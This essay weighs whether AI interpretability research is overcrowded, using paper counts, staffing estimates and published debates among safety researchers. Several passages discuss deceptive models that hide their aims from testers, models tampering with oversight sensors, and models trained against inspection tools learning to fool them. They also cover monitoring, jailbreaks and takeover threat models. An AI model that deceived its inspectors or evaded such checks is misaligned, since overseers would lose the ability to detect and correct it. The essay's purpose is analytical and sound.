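| Interpretability and understanding | 19 (55.9%) | 417 (32.5%) |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 6 (18%) | about 770 (60%) |
| Agent foundations | 6 (17.6%) | 8 (0.6%) |

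Interpretability's share of safety papers fell by more than two-fifths while its output grew 22-fold, because the other safety topics grew faster. Together they went from 15 papers to 865, a 58-fold increase. Companies released chat models during these years, and researchers began attacking and defending them in large numbers. But interpretability's share of all papers accepted by the ten conferences rose from 0.27% in 2020 to 2.07% in 2025.

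Interpretability's share fell because other topics grew even faster, so the fall is not evidence that people are leaving interpretability or that it has too few of them. Silva writes that agent foundations "almost disappeared", which is true of its share, but the number of papers a year on the topic hardly changed while the rest of the field grew.

The starting point is also uncertain because there were only 34 papers in 2020. If five of the 19 interpretability papers belonged in other categories, the share for that year would be 41% instead of 56%. Silva marks shares based on fewer than 50 papers as unstable.

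The topic labels look fairly reliable. A model from a different company repeated the second pass on a sample and chose the same topic group 85% of the time. The two models also agreed 85% of the time on whether safety was important enough to a paper for it to be counted. This is weaker evidence of reliability, because most papers passed that test and the models would often have agreed by chance. The estimate of interpretability's share of safety papers is therefore more reliable than the count of safety papers.

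A second count gives a much lower share. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,780 safety papers up to July 2025 and classified them by mitigation strategy, meaning how each paper proposes to reduce a risk. One author read the titles and abstracts and gave each paper up to three labels. Of the 3,813 labels in their tables for safety strategies, 526 (14%) are for mechanistic interpretability, compared with 944 for robustness, 559 for monitoring and evaluation, and 348 for theoretical foundations.

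Much of the difference from Silva's 35% comes from what counts as safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh include much general work on making models robust, such as 217 labels for coping with unfamiliar data. Silva classes most such work as reliability, to avoid counting ordinary product improvements as safety research. A broader definition of safety makes interpretability a smaller share of it, even if the number of interpretability papers stays the same.

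Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh started from an existing collection of peer-reviewed papers and added work from 35 research groups and a number of individuals. They would have found a different mix of topics with a different list of groups. They also acknowledge that nobody independently checked these labels.

### Money and vacancies

A funder would rather compare budgets than papers, since its grant adds money, but the public figures help little. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* gives Google DeepMind's 2024 spending as £1.3 billion and says this excludes most of the real cost, such as the computing behind its Gemini models. Even a complete total wouldn't show how much went to interpretability. The review also puts safety staff below 5% of all employees at each of five large developers, which limits how big their interpretability teams can be but doesn't give their size. It notes that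 these percentages don't count "the AIs", so they miss any research that AI systems do for the staff.

Grants cover only part of the effort, so a funder who looks only at grants can underestimate how many people work on a topic. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* records more than $1 million from Coefficient Giving for research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. The review estimates that 10 to 50 people work on this topic, but $1 million would pay for only five people for a year, assuming each costs $200,000.

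The gap is probably larger for interpretability, because companies pay for so much of it. In McAleese's list, 69 of the 122 interpretability researchers work at Anthropic or at Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability. Any estimate of what a philanthropic grant would add should include investment in companies like these, but not all of it, because a company may spend the money on sales and on products unrelated to safety. A funder needs to know how many researchers the investment pays for and how much of their work others can use.

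For someone looking for a job, the most practical measure is the number of good applicants for each post, which budgets and head counts don't show. If a laboratory has one vacancy and ten candidates of nearly equal ability, an eleventh adds very little, even if the team is tiny. But if the post has been open for a year because nobody suitable applied, one suitable candidate could add a whole researcher's work, even in a large field.

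Training programmes give an early sign of where that competition will increase. McAleese lists MATS, which trains new safety researchers, under miscellaneous with 20 FTEs, but the topics its trainees choose matter more for a forecast than the number of people it employs. If half of each intake chose interpretability, competition for posts in the field would grow well before its head count did.

### Which outside work to count

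All these figures depend on what counts as interpretability. Many researchers outside AI safety work on explainability, the wider effort to give understandable reasons for what AI systems do, such as telling an applicant why a bank's software refused a loan. Silva counts a paper as safety if it gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even if it studies only a toy model. He classifies papers on explanations for people affected by a decision as ethics, and papers on explanations of narrow or already deployed models as reliability.

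These rules exclude a lot of work. Silva compared the results with an earlier study that had labelled 344 of the same papers as explainability. Only 19% of those papers were classed as safety, about 45% were classed as reliability, and the rest were split almost evenly between ethics and general machine learning. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also have a separate set of strategies for AI ethics, with 477 labels for transparency, explainability and interpretability. Adding these to the 526 labels for mechanistic interpretability would nearly double the total.

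The counts also differ because McAleese includes only staff at organisations he considers part of AI safety, whereas anyone can write a conference paper, whatever their motive. His 122 interpretability researchers would have had to produce an average of 3.4 papers each to account for the 417 in Silva's data for 2025. Most papers have several authors, and some of the organisations he counts publish mainly on their own websites, so people he didn't count probably wrote a large part of the 417.

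Whether they should count depends on what they produce. A professor may study the internals of language models purely out of curiosity. If safety researchers can use the results, they don't have to do that work themselves, and one more safety researcher adds less. If the professor designs explanations for loan applicants, hardly any of the work replaces theirs. A simple way to allow for this is

x = s + wa

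where s is the number of researchers in the safety community, a is the number outside it, and w is the fraction of the outsiders' work that safety researchers would otherwise have to do. Suppose there are 1,000 outsiders and a tenth of their work is a substitute in this sense. Neither number is an estimate. The effective size of the field is then 122 + 0.1 × 1,000, or 222 people, and under logarithmic returns one more person adds 55% as much as the count of 122 would suggest.

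Alternatives to interpretability need the same adjustment. Agent foundations has only 8 FTEs in McAleese's list, but philosophers and economists have long studied how agents should make decisions, without AI in mind. If an eightieth of the work of 1,000 of them were useful to agent foundations, the field's effective size would more than double. A comparison that counts academics only for interpretability will make it look more crowded than it is.

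Researchers who need several years of training should also consider how large the field will be when they enter it. If interpretability grew by 21% a year from 2025, its 122 people would become 216 by 2028. Under logarithmic returns, one more person would then add 56% as much as in 2025. This would affect the choice between interpretability and agent foundations only if the two fields grew at different rates. If agent foundations also grew by 21% a year, from 8 people to 14, its marginal value would fall by the same proportion.

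The paper counts suggest that the difference has been large. In 2020 there were about three interpretability papers for every one on agent foundations, and by 2025 there were about fifty. Critch also forecast that interpretability would become less neglected much faster than agent foundations by 2030. Conference papers on interpretability grew by 85% a year over this period, about four times McAleese's estimate of the growth rate for all technical safety staff. At that rate there would be more than 2,600 such papers in 2028, but conferences may not accept that many, and extending the trend is not much better than guessing.

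### Empty corners of a full field

Even if interpretability as a whole has enough people, parts of it may have very few. Of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 526 labels for mechanistic interpretability, 119 are for automated interpretability, in which software does some of the explaining, and 66 are for circuit analysis. Only 26 are for sparse autoencoders and 26 for studying how a network's internal structure develops during training.

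The figure for sparse autoencoders is surprising, because *Shallow Review* lists 44 pieces of work on them and closely related methods from a single year, more than for any other interpretability agenda. The review covers blog posts as well as papers, runs to the end of November 2025 and classifies the work differently. Someone who relied on the labels alone could conclude that sparse autoencoders were neglected and join the busiest part of the field. The review lists little work on some other agendas, including only three pieces on causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out an algorithm that researchers have proposed for it.

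Much the same happens across AI safety. In six years of conference papers, Silva found 761 on interpretability, two on control, three on model organisms (models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them) and one on biological risk. Yet *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 22 pieces of work on control from about one year. Silva's data exclude workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, where control researchers mostly publish. A topic with two conference papers may therefore have dozens of people working on it.

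Publication counts are also a poor guide to staffing because product teams may have little reason to write up what they do. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment as a whole, but it lists only 16 outputs for iterative alignment after the initial training, fewer than for control. For pragmatic interpretability, it estimates 30 to 60 people and lists only three outputs.

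Almost any project looks neglected if it is described narrowly enough. A dozen people may work on probes for dishonesty while nobody works on probes for dishonesty in medical chatbots. But if the dozen could move to medical chatbots in a month, or if their probes already work there, the narrower topic isn't really neglected. It is more useful to group people who could do one another's work without much retraining. By that standard, someone who trains sparse autoencoders and someone who builds probes probably belong in the same group, but a specialist in decision theory does not.

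### Errors in the lists

McAleese first listed Apart Research, an organisation that runs research events, twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. When a reader asked about it, he removed the duplicate, and the remaining row now has 30. The total in his technical table is still 645, although the rows add up to 629. These errors are small, but they show that nobody had checked the rows against the total, which a reader can do in a few minutes.

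Missing organisations are harder to spot and probably a more serious problem. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI told McAleese that the center had about 18 technical staff, not 10, that his list left out many Chinese groups, and that a lot of university safety research happens outside self-described AI safety organisations. McAleese agreed that he was counting the staff of AI safety organisations as a stand-in for the size of the field. This method may undercount interpretability in particular, since much of it is ordinary university research.

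*Shallow Review* has an entry on a programme at the company AE Studio that looks for good alignment ideas other people have overlooked. AE Studio reported that the entry gave invented titles for three of the company's outputs, although the links led to the right pages. The entry also cited a critique that didn't seem to exist, with a placeholder instead of a web address. AE Studio thought a language model had made up the titles and couldn't tell how many other entries had the same fault. The reviewers have said that they wrote the text themselves and disclosed where they had used language models.

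The error would not have changed a count of AE Studio's outputs, because all three were real. But it got through in the part of the review that is easiest to check, where a reader only has to follow a link. The estimate that 30 to 60 people work on pragmatic interpretability can't be checked that way. Before basing a career decision or a large grant on such a figure, it would be sensible to ask two or three people in the area to name everyone they know who works on it.

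That matters most for small fields. Adding five missing people would raise McAleese's total for interpretability by 4% and his total for agent foundations by more than 60%. The ratio between the two fields is about 5 to 1 if he missed half of the people in agent foundations and none of Anthropic's researchers work on interpretability. It is about 21 to 1 if his figure for agent foundations is right and everyone he counts at the three large companies works on interpretability. Interpretability is clearly the larger field either way. We can't tell from these data whether interpretability, with 122 people, is larger than evaluations, with 100.

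## The case for sending the next researcher elsewhere

People who call interpretability crowded seldom set out the whole of their argument. As numbered premises it runs like this:

1. Interpretability attracts a large share of the people who work on AI safety.
2. Many of them choose it for reasons unrelated to how much it improves safety.
3. In a large field, each added researcher achieves less than the one before.
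4. Other problems in AI safety also matter, and too few people work on them.
5. The next researcher should therefore look for work on those problems.

Interpretability could be large because everybody chose well, so its size alone doesn't show that the next researcher should go elsewhere. A large head count is evidence of a mistake only when combined with the claim about people's reasons for choosing the field.

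### Where newcomers go

Interpretability has a large share of current staff and papers, but in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie worried more about newcomers to the field. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training programme for safety researchers, were on interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons. The interpretability groups at MATS were among the hardest to get into, and Segerie thought rejected applicants were losing their motivation.

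Doing a student project in interpretability doesn't commit anyone to a career in it. Someone who had run a round of ARENA replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering and group work, and that trainees leaned towards interpretability partly because they spent so much time around people doing it. Even so, the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who disagreed strongly with most of the critique, accepted in a comment that these numbers probably showed people giving interpretability too much weight.

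The numbers are now more than three years old. When Segerie reviewed his post around the start of 2025, he was pleased that ARENA, MATS and the ML4Good training camps had broadened what they taught. Showing that large numbers of newcomers still go into interpretability would require more recent evidence than his.

### Why people choose interpretability

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a short 2024 post by plex on the discussion site LessWrong, offers a commercial explanation. The space race took 4.4% of the United States federal budget at its peak. Plex found this surprising until a friend pointed out that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. Plex suspects something similar of AI companies. Looking inside a model can show a company where the model is inefficient, so researchers who believe they are doing pure safety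 work may be building tools for better products. Plex advises them to ask who will cite their work, since almost anyone can imagine a good use for it.

The history is less certain than the post suggests. One commenter pointed out that launch vehicles took less than half of the Apollo budget, and that much of the rest went on spacecraft, which are little use for delivering warheads. Another thought the United States mainly wanted to impress neutral countries. AI companies may also want to impress outsiders. A third suggested that safety research helps a company recruit talented people and look responsible to regulators, which it could do without improving the company's products.

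The commercial explanation also wrongly predicts that training models on human feedback would be more popular than interpretability. That training makes models follow instructions, which customers pay for, and one commenter observed that company leaders find interpretability vastly less appealing. Another guessed, from experience, that direct commercial use accounts for less than half of the funding for company staff who work on preventing an AI takeover. Amodei hopes to turn interpretability into a business advantage, so the commercial motive exists in at least one large company, but that doesn't show it explains why the field is so big.

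Commenters offered several other explanations:

- **Projects are well scoped.** A newcomer can finish one in a few months and see whether it worked.
- **The work is respectable.** An academic can take it up without first accepting unusual views about superintelligence.
- **The skills transfer.** Someone who has studied the internals of language models can apply for well-paid jobs in ordinary machine learning.
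- **Companies know how to judge it.** It resembles the engineering they already do, so they can tell good candidates from bad ones.

One way to sort these attractions is to ask whether each would remain if interpretability did nothing for safety. Respectability, transferable skills and easy hiring would remain, so they are reasons to suspect that too many people have joined the field. Fast feedback is harder to classify, because it attracts people by letting them find and correct their mistakes, which also makes a field more tractable. It makes safety more tractable only if the quick results are relevant to safety.

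Pay and career prospects help explain why interpretability is larger than agent foundations, but not any lead it may have over evaluations. Testing models for dangerous abilities takes engineering skills that are just as marketable, so career motives should push people towards experimental work in general. One commenter also suggested that the cause might run the other way, with people who already enjoy machine learning choosing the safety work that suits them, in which case their choice reflects a real advantage.

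The size of the possible error matters as well as its existence. Suppose that of the 604 technical safety staff in McAleese's count, 80 ought to work on interpretability instead of 122, and the other 42 ought to be spread proportionally over everything else. Everything else would then have 524 people instead of 482. Under logarithmic returns, one more person would add

(524/482) ÷ (80/122) ≈ 1.7

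times as much elsewhere, on average, as in interpretability. Under square-root returns the figure is about 1.3. So even if a third of the field had joined for the wrong reasons, someone twice as good at interpretability as at the alternatives should still join it. Particular alternatives could be much more neglected than the average, but then the argument has to be about those alternatives.

### Searching where the light is

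John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) draws on the old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth thinks most alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has similarly ended up on problems that are easier to study rather than the ones that need solving.

Wentworth imagines two new researchers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when nobody can check. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He produces small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep funding him. They can easily tell that he is making progress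 on something, but can hardly measure whether it helps humanity survive. Across a whole field, this process keeps people on easy problems, whether or not those problems are valuable. Wentworth notes that the easy problems might still be the right ones, since the process would look the same either way.

A third researcher, Carol, notices that a model could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders for a few seconds how to manage without reliable feedback, sees no way to begin, and turns back to something easier. She then justifies this, for instance by saying that her simpler version is useful marginal progress. Wentworth thinks anyone who flinches like this will always find a justification. That makes his account hard to refute, because someone with sound reasons for choosing the simpler problem would say much the same thing as Carol.

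Wentworth assumes that most researchers are searching in the wrong place, and refers readers to other essays instead of arguing for it. A reviewer on LessWrong objected that much of what he calls streetlighting is researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems. Another found his account of flinching insightful, but thought researchers with good taste can do valuable work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the central problem. The history of AI partly supports this. A commenter recalled that many language researchers dismissed early neural networks as shallow pattern matching that made no progress on real understanding, and that those networks led to today's models. The same commenter estimated that at least 90% of papers at a leading machine learning conference were useless for building general AI, even while the technology advanced alarmingly fast. Wentworth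 replied that he was complaining less about the amount of bad work than about which work becomes popular.

Wentworth also largely exempted interpretability. In the same exchange, he wrote that the field was much closer to what he wanted than most alignment work, although he thought 90% of it was poor. He wrote that it might handle the core problems if it had about ten times as long as there seemed to be. He dismissed several popular alternatives, including research on overseeing stronger models and on training models to misbehave so they can be studied, as basically useless for aligning AI much smarter than people. His argument therefore doesn't support leaving interpretability for one of those alternatives.

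Wentworth's remedy is another problem for the case. He thinks that making any progress on the hard problems takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of someone with a physics PhD, and that nothing can replace years of study. If he is right, the typical newcomer who avoids interpretability to work on a hard problem will end up like Alice. His argument supports recruiting different people far more than redirecting the ones who already come.

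### What another researcher would add

Segerie attacked the value of the research itself. Neel Nanda had listed 20 theories of impact, meaning chains of steps by which interpretability might lead to a better outcome, and Segerie rejected most of them.

His main objection is that other methods usually do the same job more easily. For example, some models quite suddenly learn during training to copy a random sequence from earlier in the text. Researchers could find this by testing the models' behavior, and then used interpretability to link the change to particular components. Segerie thought that if Google DeepMind ever announced it had found deception in a model, it would most likely have done so through ordinary prompting. He also complained that people judge interpretability more generously than other research. In 2023 a team found ways to break the safety training of leading models without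 interpreting their internals, and he suspected the safety community would have "go[ne] wild" if interpretability researchers had done the same.

Abram Demski, who was considering interpretability work himself, replied that much of this amounted to saying that existing work was unimpressive, and that people could simply do better work. That is a reasonable defence of the field's potential, but it helps less in estimating how likely better work is, because the record so far is part of the evidence.

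Segerie also complained that researchers expect interpretability to serve too many goals, when it would be better to pursue each goal directly. A tool that helped a little with each of ten problems could be worth more than one that solved a single problem, but a team with 20 possible justifications can always fall back on another when one fails. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind gave a partial answer in the same discussion. He likes applying interpretability to practical tasks, such as fixing a fault in a model, because a team that doesn't understand what is going on will fail at the task. At the time, he didn't expect this to beat existing methods.

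Shah also gave a rare first-hand example of diminishing returns. He had become less excited about reverse-engineering by hand how models carry out simple algorithms. Researchers still learned something from such projects, but they kept using the same well-tested techniques and didn't advance the field as much as they could have. This supports the third premise for one kind of interpretability project. But Shah favoured other kinds of interpretability work instead, so the next researcher might avoid the crowd without leaving the field.

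Ngo thought working backwards from a desired outcome was poorly suited to novel science, since nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. He considered interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of neural networks. Segerie answered that this argument "proves too much", since it would excuse any basic research from having to be justified. Unforeseen uses are a real benefit, but agent foundations and the theory of learning could have them too, so they aren't a reason to choose interpretability unless someone explains why it should have more.

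The case for going elsewhere is also weaker for a researcher who plans to build probes than for one who plans to map every circuit. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that mechanistic interpretability would probably have to meet very ambitious goals to be useful. His standard was that researchers could pick a part of the network at random and explain it so well that a network built from such explanations performed like one trained with 90% of the original computing power. For a model with a trillion weights, he estimated, the full explanation would run to at least 200,000 pages. Existing explanations fell far short of his standard, even for parts that researchers had picked because they were easy. He saw a clearer route to usefulness for broader methods that look for high-level properties.

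The most systematic reply to Segerie, Dmitry Vaintrob's *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, addresses three general doubts. One is that a network could in principle hide its deception so well that no tool would find it. Vaintrob agrees that this is possible but expects training to produce a much narrower, more readable kind of network. Another doubt is that explaining a whole network would take too much work. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford University page, describes a version of this doubt, that faithful explanations of complex systems become too complex to be useful. Vaintrob answers that deception is a large-scale behaviour, so researchers may be able to check for it without tracking every small part, much as an engineer can judge a bridge without modelling its crystals.

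Vaintrob sympathizes most with the worry that interpretability will mature too late. He thinks existing methods might need only mild extensions, but he gives none of his optimistic stories more than a 50% chance. He says that none of these stories makes interpretability more important than coordination, black-box testing or agent foundations. In terms of Cotton-Barratt's model, he gives reasons to believe that p, the probability of success, is well above zero. That is enough to justify having the field, but it doesn't settle whether the field needs another researcher.

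Segerie's review of his own post shows how much the evidence changed the views of a prominent critic. He marked each claim with a symbol to show how likely he now thought it was to be right.

| Claim from 2023 | Segerie's confidence around the start of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Most goals are easier to reach without interpretability | 30–70% |
| Interpretability can't yet detect deception | 30–70% |
| Interpretability predicts future systems poorly | Over 90% |
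| It gives people a false sense of control | 70–90% |
| Using it for safety could also advance AI capabilities | 10–30% |
| The world is too uncoordinated for public interpretability research | Under 10% |
| AI safety needs a more diverse range of work | Over 90% |

Both sparse autoencoders and the probe from MacDiarmid and colleagues had worked better than he expected, though he wondered whether the probe would work on a model that nobody had trained to misbehave. He admitted that he had undervalued scientific understanding for its own sake. But he still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat more traditional ones at a practical goal on a realistic task. He mentioned one company's promising result but thought it might be a toy example.

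His view of priorities hardly changed. This is consistent with his finding interpretability more promising, since he thought neighbouring fields had improved faster. But he had also co-founded the French Center for AI Safety to pursue the kind of work he had recommended, so his confidence that it was the better choice, though sincere, is evidence from someone with a stake in the answer.

### The worry about speeding up AI

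If interpretability research makes AI more dangerous, moving people out of it would help even if they did nothing useful afterwards. This argument doesn't depend on how crowded the field is, so it would apply to the first researcher as much as to the next one.

Interpretability research by safety researchers could shorten the time left to prepare for powerful AI, because understanding why a network works might help people build a better one. Segerie pointed to new network designs influenced by findings about how models copy earlier text, and to a speed-up method that closely resembled an interpretability tool. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* cites one such design, Hyena, whose developers evaluated it with benchmarks from mechanistic interpretability.

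Segerie also cited Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had encouraged interpretability researchers to keep their work closed if it could significantly advance AI capabilities. Soares still thought it was important to grow the field, and he called interpretability some of the best research that large numbers of people could pursue step by step. In 2023 he guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would matter much for capabilities, but he expected that to change before interpretability succeeded well enough to help decide how AI turns out. He favoured a network of organisations that would share findings only with one another.

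One commenter on plex's post replied that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major contribution to capabilities that wouldn't have happened anyway. The commenter gave little weight to Hyena, because a paper introducing a technique is poor evidence that the technique is any good. Another commenter argued that the influence could be real but diffuse. Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, had shaped how many people think about neural networks, and some of them had presumably gone on to build better ones. The commenter compared this to a popular algebra textbook, which must have helped machine learning somehow even though nobody can point to the result. That may be true, but the same argument applies to most good teaching about neural networks, including the courses that train safety researchers.

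Segerie himself has largely withdrawn the objection. In his review, he noted that interpretability hadn't significantly boosted capabilities and that using it to remove abilities from a model seemed easier than using it to add them. He still wouldn't be very surprised if it led to a way of training models on much less data. Plex, however, later stood by the claim that interpretability has strong potential to increase capabilities.

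By 2026 some companies openly wanted to use interpretability to build models as well as to inspect them. Goodfire's *intentional design* describes current training as guesswork, in which developers train a model, test it and adjust the set-up for the next attempt. The company wants to steer the process while it runs. If this works, developers could prevent unwanted behaviour instead of discovering it afterwards, and could presumably also train more capable models with less waste. Goodfire is describing what it believes it can develop, which shows that commercial interest has grown but not that interpretability has made models more capable. Large companies keep much of their training secret, so outsiders could miss such a contribution if it had already happened.

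Commercial use might even help. One commenter argued that companies would have a reason to keep models interpretable if that made the models worth more to them. Without such a reason, a developer might give up readable reasoning for a small gain in performance.

The harm argument supports leaving interpretability only if the researcher's next field would do less harm. Shah pointed out that the dual-use objection applies to any technique for building aligned models. So does the worry that a model trained to satisfy a safety tool may learn to fool it. Plex's post quotes Andrew Critch as saying that ChatGPT could never have reached 100 million users so quickly if it hadn't been helpful. On that view, a researcher who left interpretability to work on making models follow instructions would probably speed up the industry more. Only work that companies have little use for, such as some agent foundations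 or governance research, avoids the problem.

A different concern, that interpretability gives people too much confidence, has held up better. Segerie still holds it, and his review quotes an account of a policy memo that called safety advocates silly because mechanistic interpretability had been "solved". Removing one researcher would hardly affect this harm, but it would directly decrease if researchers described their results with more restraint.

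### Whether the alternatives are better

Segerie's many alternatives included technical work to support regulation, such as audits and monitoring; benchmarks for dangerous abilities; demonstrations that show policymakers what can go wrong; criticism of other research programmes; and explaining the risks to the public. He also wanted developers to keep models reasoning in plain English, so that people could read the models' plans without examining their internals. He wrote that he wouldn't argue much for these options in the post. Ngo objected that a list wasn't an argument, and Segerie conceded that he hadn't made the positive case and hoped to do so in another post. Ngo also thought most research on coordination was shallow, because it helped people act now without showing them how to act better later.

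This is the weakest part of critics' usual argument against interpretability, because showing that one method works badly doesn't show that other methods work better. Segerie had relied on Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, for the point that detecting deception would take far more advanced interpretability than anyone had. Hubinger replied that he thought the other methods were even harder. He was particularly sceptical about reading a model's written reasoning, since a model doesn't have to write out its deception legibly.

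In his review, Segerie judged that most of the lines of research on his list had advanced considerably and had done more for safety than interpretability had. But their success also drew people in, and by 2025 evaluations had nearly as many staff as interpretability by McAleese's count. A researcher who follows Segerie's 2023 advice today may be leaving one busy field for another, so a claim that a problem lacks people needs checking again before someone acts on it.

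Shah also noticed that most of the list was aimed at slowing AI down or regulating it, and suggested that a fitting title would have been "against almost every theory of impact of alignment". Segerie largely agreed. He thought governance deserved more of the money that went to alignment, and had picked interpretability as a narrower target to practise his writing on. Readers who take the post as a reason to choose control or debate over interpretability therefore miss the comparison he cared about most, which was between alignment and governance.

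It also makes the move harder. One commenter objected that research effort isn't interchangeable. A funder can pay for more people to work on a vague problem, but they may do poor work if they never feel they are making progress or can't tell what problem they are solving. The commenter still thought that someone able to do either good interpretability work or good conceptual work should choose the conceptual work, because fewer people can. An adjustment for this is to multiply each field's marginal value by f, the person's own productivity there, and to move from field A to field B only if

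f_B × (k_B/x_B) > f_A × (k_A/x_A)

A machine learning engineer with no policy experience may be much less effective in governance than in interpretability. The argument for looking elsewhere first is strongest for a student who has not specialised yet, because they have less to lose. Someone who has spent five years learning interpretability would need a specific opening in another field, with evidence that it needs their existing skills, to justify switching.

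## The case that most routes to a good outcome need interpretability

Defenders of interpretability reply that most routes to a good outcome with advanced AI depend on it, so the field ought to be big.

Interpretability is necessary for a route to a good outcome if the route fails without it, helpful if it adds something the best alternative doesn't, and replaceable if another method would do about as well. The claim that most routes need interpretability could mean any of these, but the argument is only as strong as it sounds if "need" means "necessary".

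### Plans that assume a look inside

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares ways of building powerful AI with machine learning. All of them have to deal with the possibility that developers reward the right behaviour and still end up with a model that has some other aim. In the worst case, the model is deceptive and behaves well only because it expects people to check. Six of the proposals use transparency (interpretability) tools to look for such problems. In one, developers train an AI in an environment that rewards honesty and cooperation, then inspect it before anyone uses it. In the other five, developers train the model on the judgments of an overseer, who estimates how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe and may use the same tools to decide.

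One of the six, called microscope AI, can't work without interpretability. Developers train a model only to predict data, use interpretability to find out what it has learned, and then use that knowledge to make decisions themselves. The AI never acts in the world, so the whole benefit comes from understanding its internals.

All 11 proposals therefore leave a place for interpretability, but they are a poor sample of the routes to a good outcome. Hubinger chose them and wrote his own version of each. Most earlier work on these ideas had focused on what to reward, and he added how developers would check the result. He also left out every route that doesn't build advanced AI with today's methods, such as an international agreement not to build it.

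*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) covers a wider range of routes. Its 20 entries include helping other safety researchers see why a model misbehaves, supporting regulation, and letting rival developers check each other's systems. Many of the entries overlap, as Nanda acknowledged, so interpretability offers fewer independent chances to help than the count suggests. For example, the list separates auditing a finished model, auditing it for deception and auditing it during training, but a model that learned early enough to hide its reasoning from the tools could defeat all three.

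A small discussion group rated 19 of the entries. Speeding up other alignment research rated highest, followed by auditing for deception and auditing in general. Cooperation between developers rated lowest, just below regulation. Nanda called the ratings off-the-cuff, and they deserve little weight, but they suggest that even people interested in interpretability thought some of these routes were much weaker than others.

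Interpretability has a smaller part in the plan described in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025). Developers must first get an AI to follow instructions in situations where it can't do serious harm. They must then make sure it isn't faking, learn how its behaviour carries over to dangerous situations, and give it instructions that rule out harmful acts. The main difficulty is that nobody can safely test whether an AI would take a real opportunity to seize control, because the test would have to offer one. Carlsmith lists the opacity of AI systems as one of five things that make this harder.

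Carlsmith also expects researchers to learn a great deal from studying behaviour alone. They can test an AI in an enormous number of safe situations, change one detail at a time, and watch how its responses shift during training. People already judge one another by behaviour. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance and nobody has scanned his brain. An AI may be less like a friend than its behaviour suggests, but researchers can test it far more thoroughly than they could test a person.

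Even his tools for reducing opacity don't all come from interpretability. Developers could build an AI agent from parts that are individually opaque but work together in a way people can follow, or switch to a more transparent kind of AI. He warns that interpretability may face a deeper barrier because a superhuman system might use concepts people can't grasp.

Amodei gave interpretability the largest role. In his 2025 essay, he traced many AI risks, including misuse, to the opacity of models. Developers currently find jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, by trial and error. He wrote that if they could see inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

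### What could take its place

These sources suggest five main ways interpretability could make AI safer. The table gives a judgment on each as of late 2026.

| Route | Role of interpretability | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking models before release | Helpful, and perhaps necessary if a model hides its aims from testers | Behavioural tests, automated red-teaming, staged temptations |
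| Monitoring models in use | Helpful, and more so as models write down less of their reasoning | Reading the chain of thought, watching actions, restricting what the model can do |
| Investigating incidents | Replaceable for finding out what happened, helpful for finding out why | Transcripts, logs, rerunning the model in altered situations |
| Learning how training shapes behaviour | Replaceable for failures that tests can measure, helpful for others | Training experiments scored by behaviour |
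| Giving regulators evidence | Mostly replaceable | Incident reports, demonstrations, company disclosures |

The case that interpretability is necessary is strongest for checks before release. A model that can tell when people are testing it can give them whatever answers they want, but it gets no direct feedback on how its thoughts look to someone inspecting its internals. Nanda compared this to having aliens read his mind, since he would have no idea how to hide deceptive thoughts from them. A commenter on *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* thought five-year-olds would be a better comparison, because the worry is about models much cleverer than the people inspecting them.

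Black-box testers also have ways to deal with a model that suspects it is being tested. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, suggested editing the model's written reasoning so that it believes it has already ruled out being tested, or setting traps that tempt it to reveal its intentions. Testers could also question many copies that can't coordinate their answers and look for inconsistencies. For jailbreaks, black-box methods have already done much of what developers need. Anthropic had been paying hundreds of outsiders to find jailbreaks, and in February 2026 it set a goal of matching them with its own method. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal in October with an automated system, tested on the filters that guard against biological weapons. Finding jailbreaks faster falls short of Amodei's hope of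 blocking them all, but it leaves less for interpretability to add.

An audit is also useful only if it changes what happens afterward. Rohin Shah pointed out in the comments on Nanda's list that if a model is safe, it would have been safe without the audit. If it is dangerous, its developer can hold it back, but a less careful rival may then release a similar one. Another commenter added that a developer who doesn't understand why a model failed has no reason to expect the next attempt to go better. Shah later decided that he had understated the value of audits, because rivals may feel less pressure to race against a company if they know it inspects its models deeply. The value of this route therefore depends partly on what other companies do.

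Shah preferred to use interpretability tools during training, to steer a model away from deception before it became good at deceiving. Hubinger also thought that dealing with deception would probably require checks during training, because a model already trying to trick its inspectors might succeed. But a model trained to pass an inspection can learn to pass it without becoming safe, and Nanda expected training against the tools to break them. One possible compromise is to train with some tools and reserve others for the audit.

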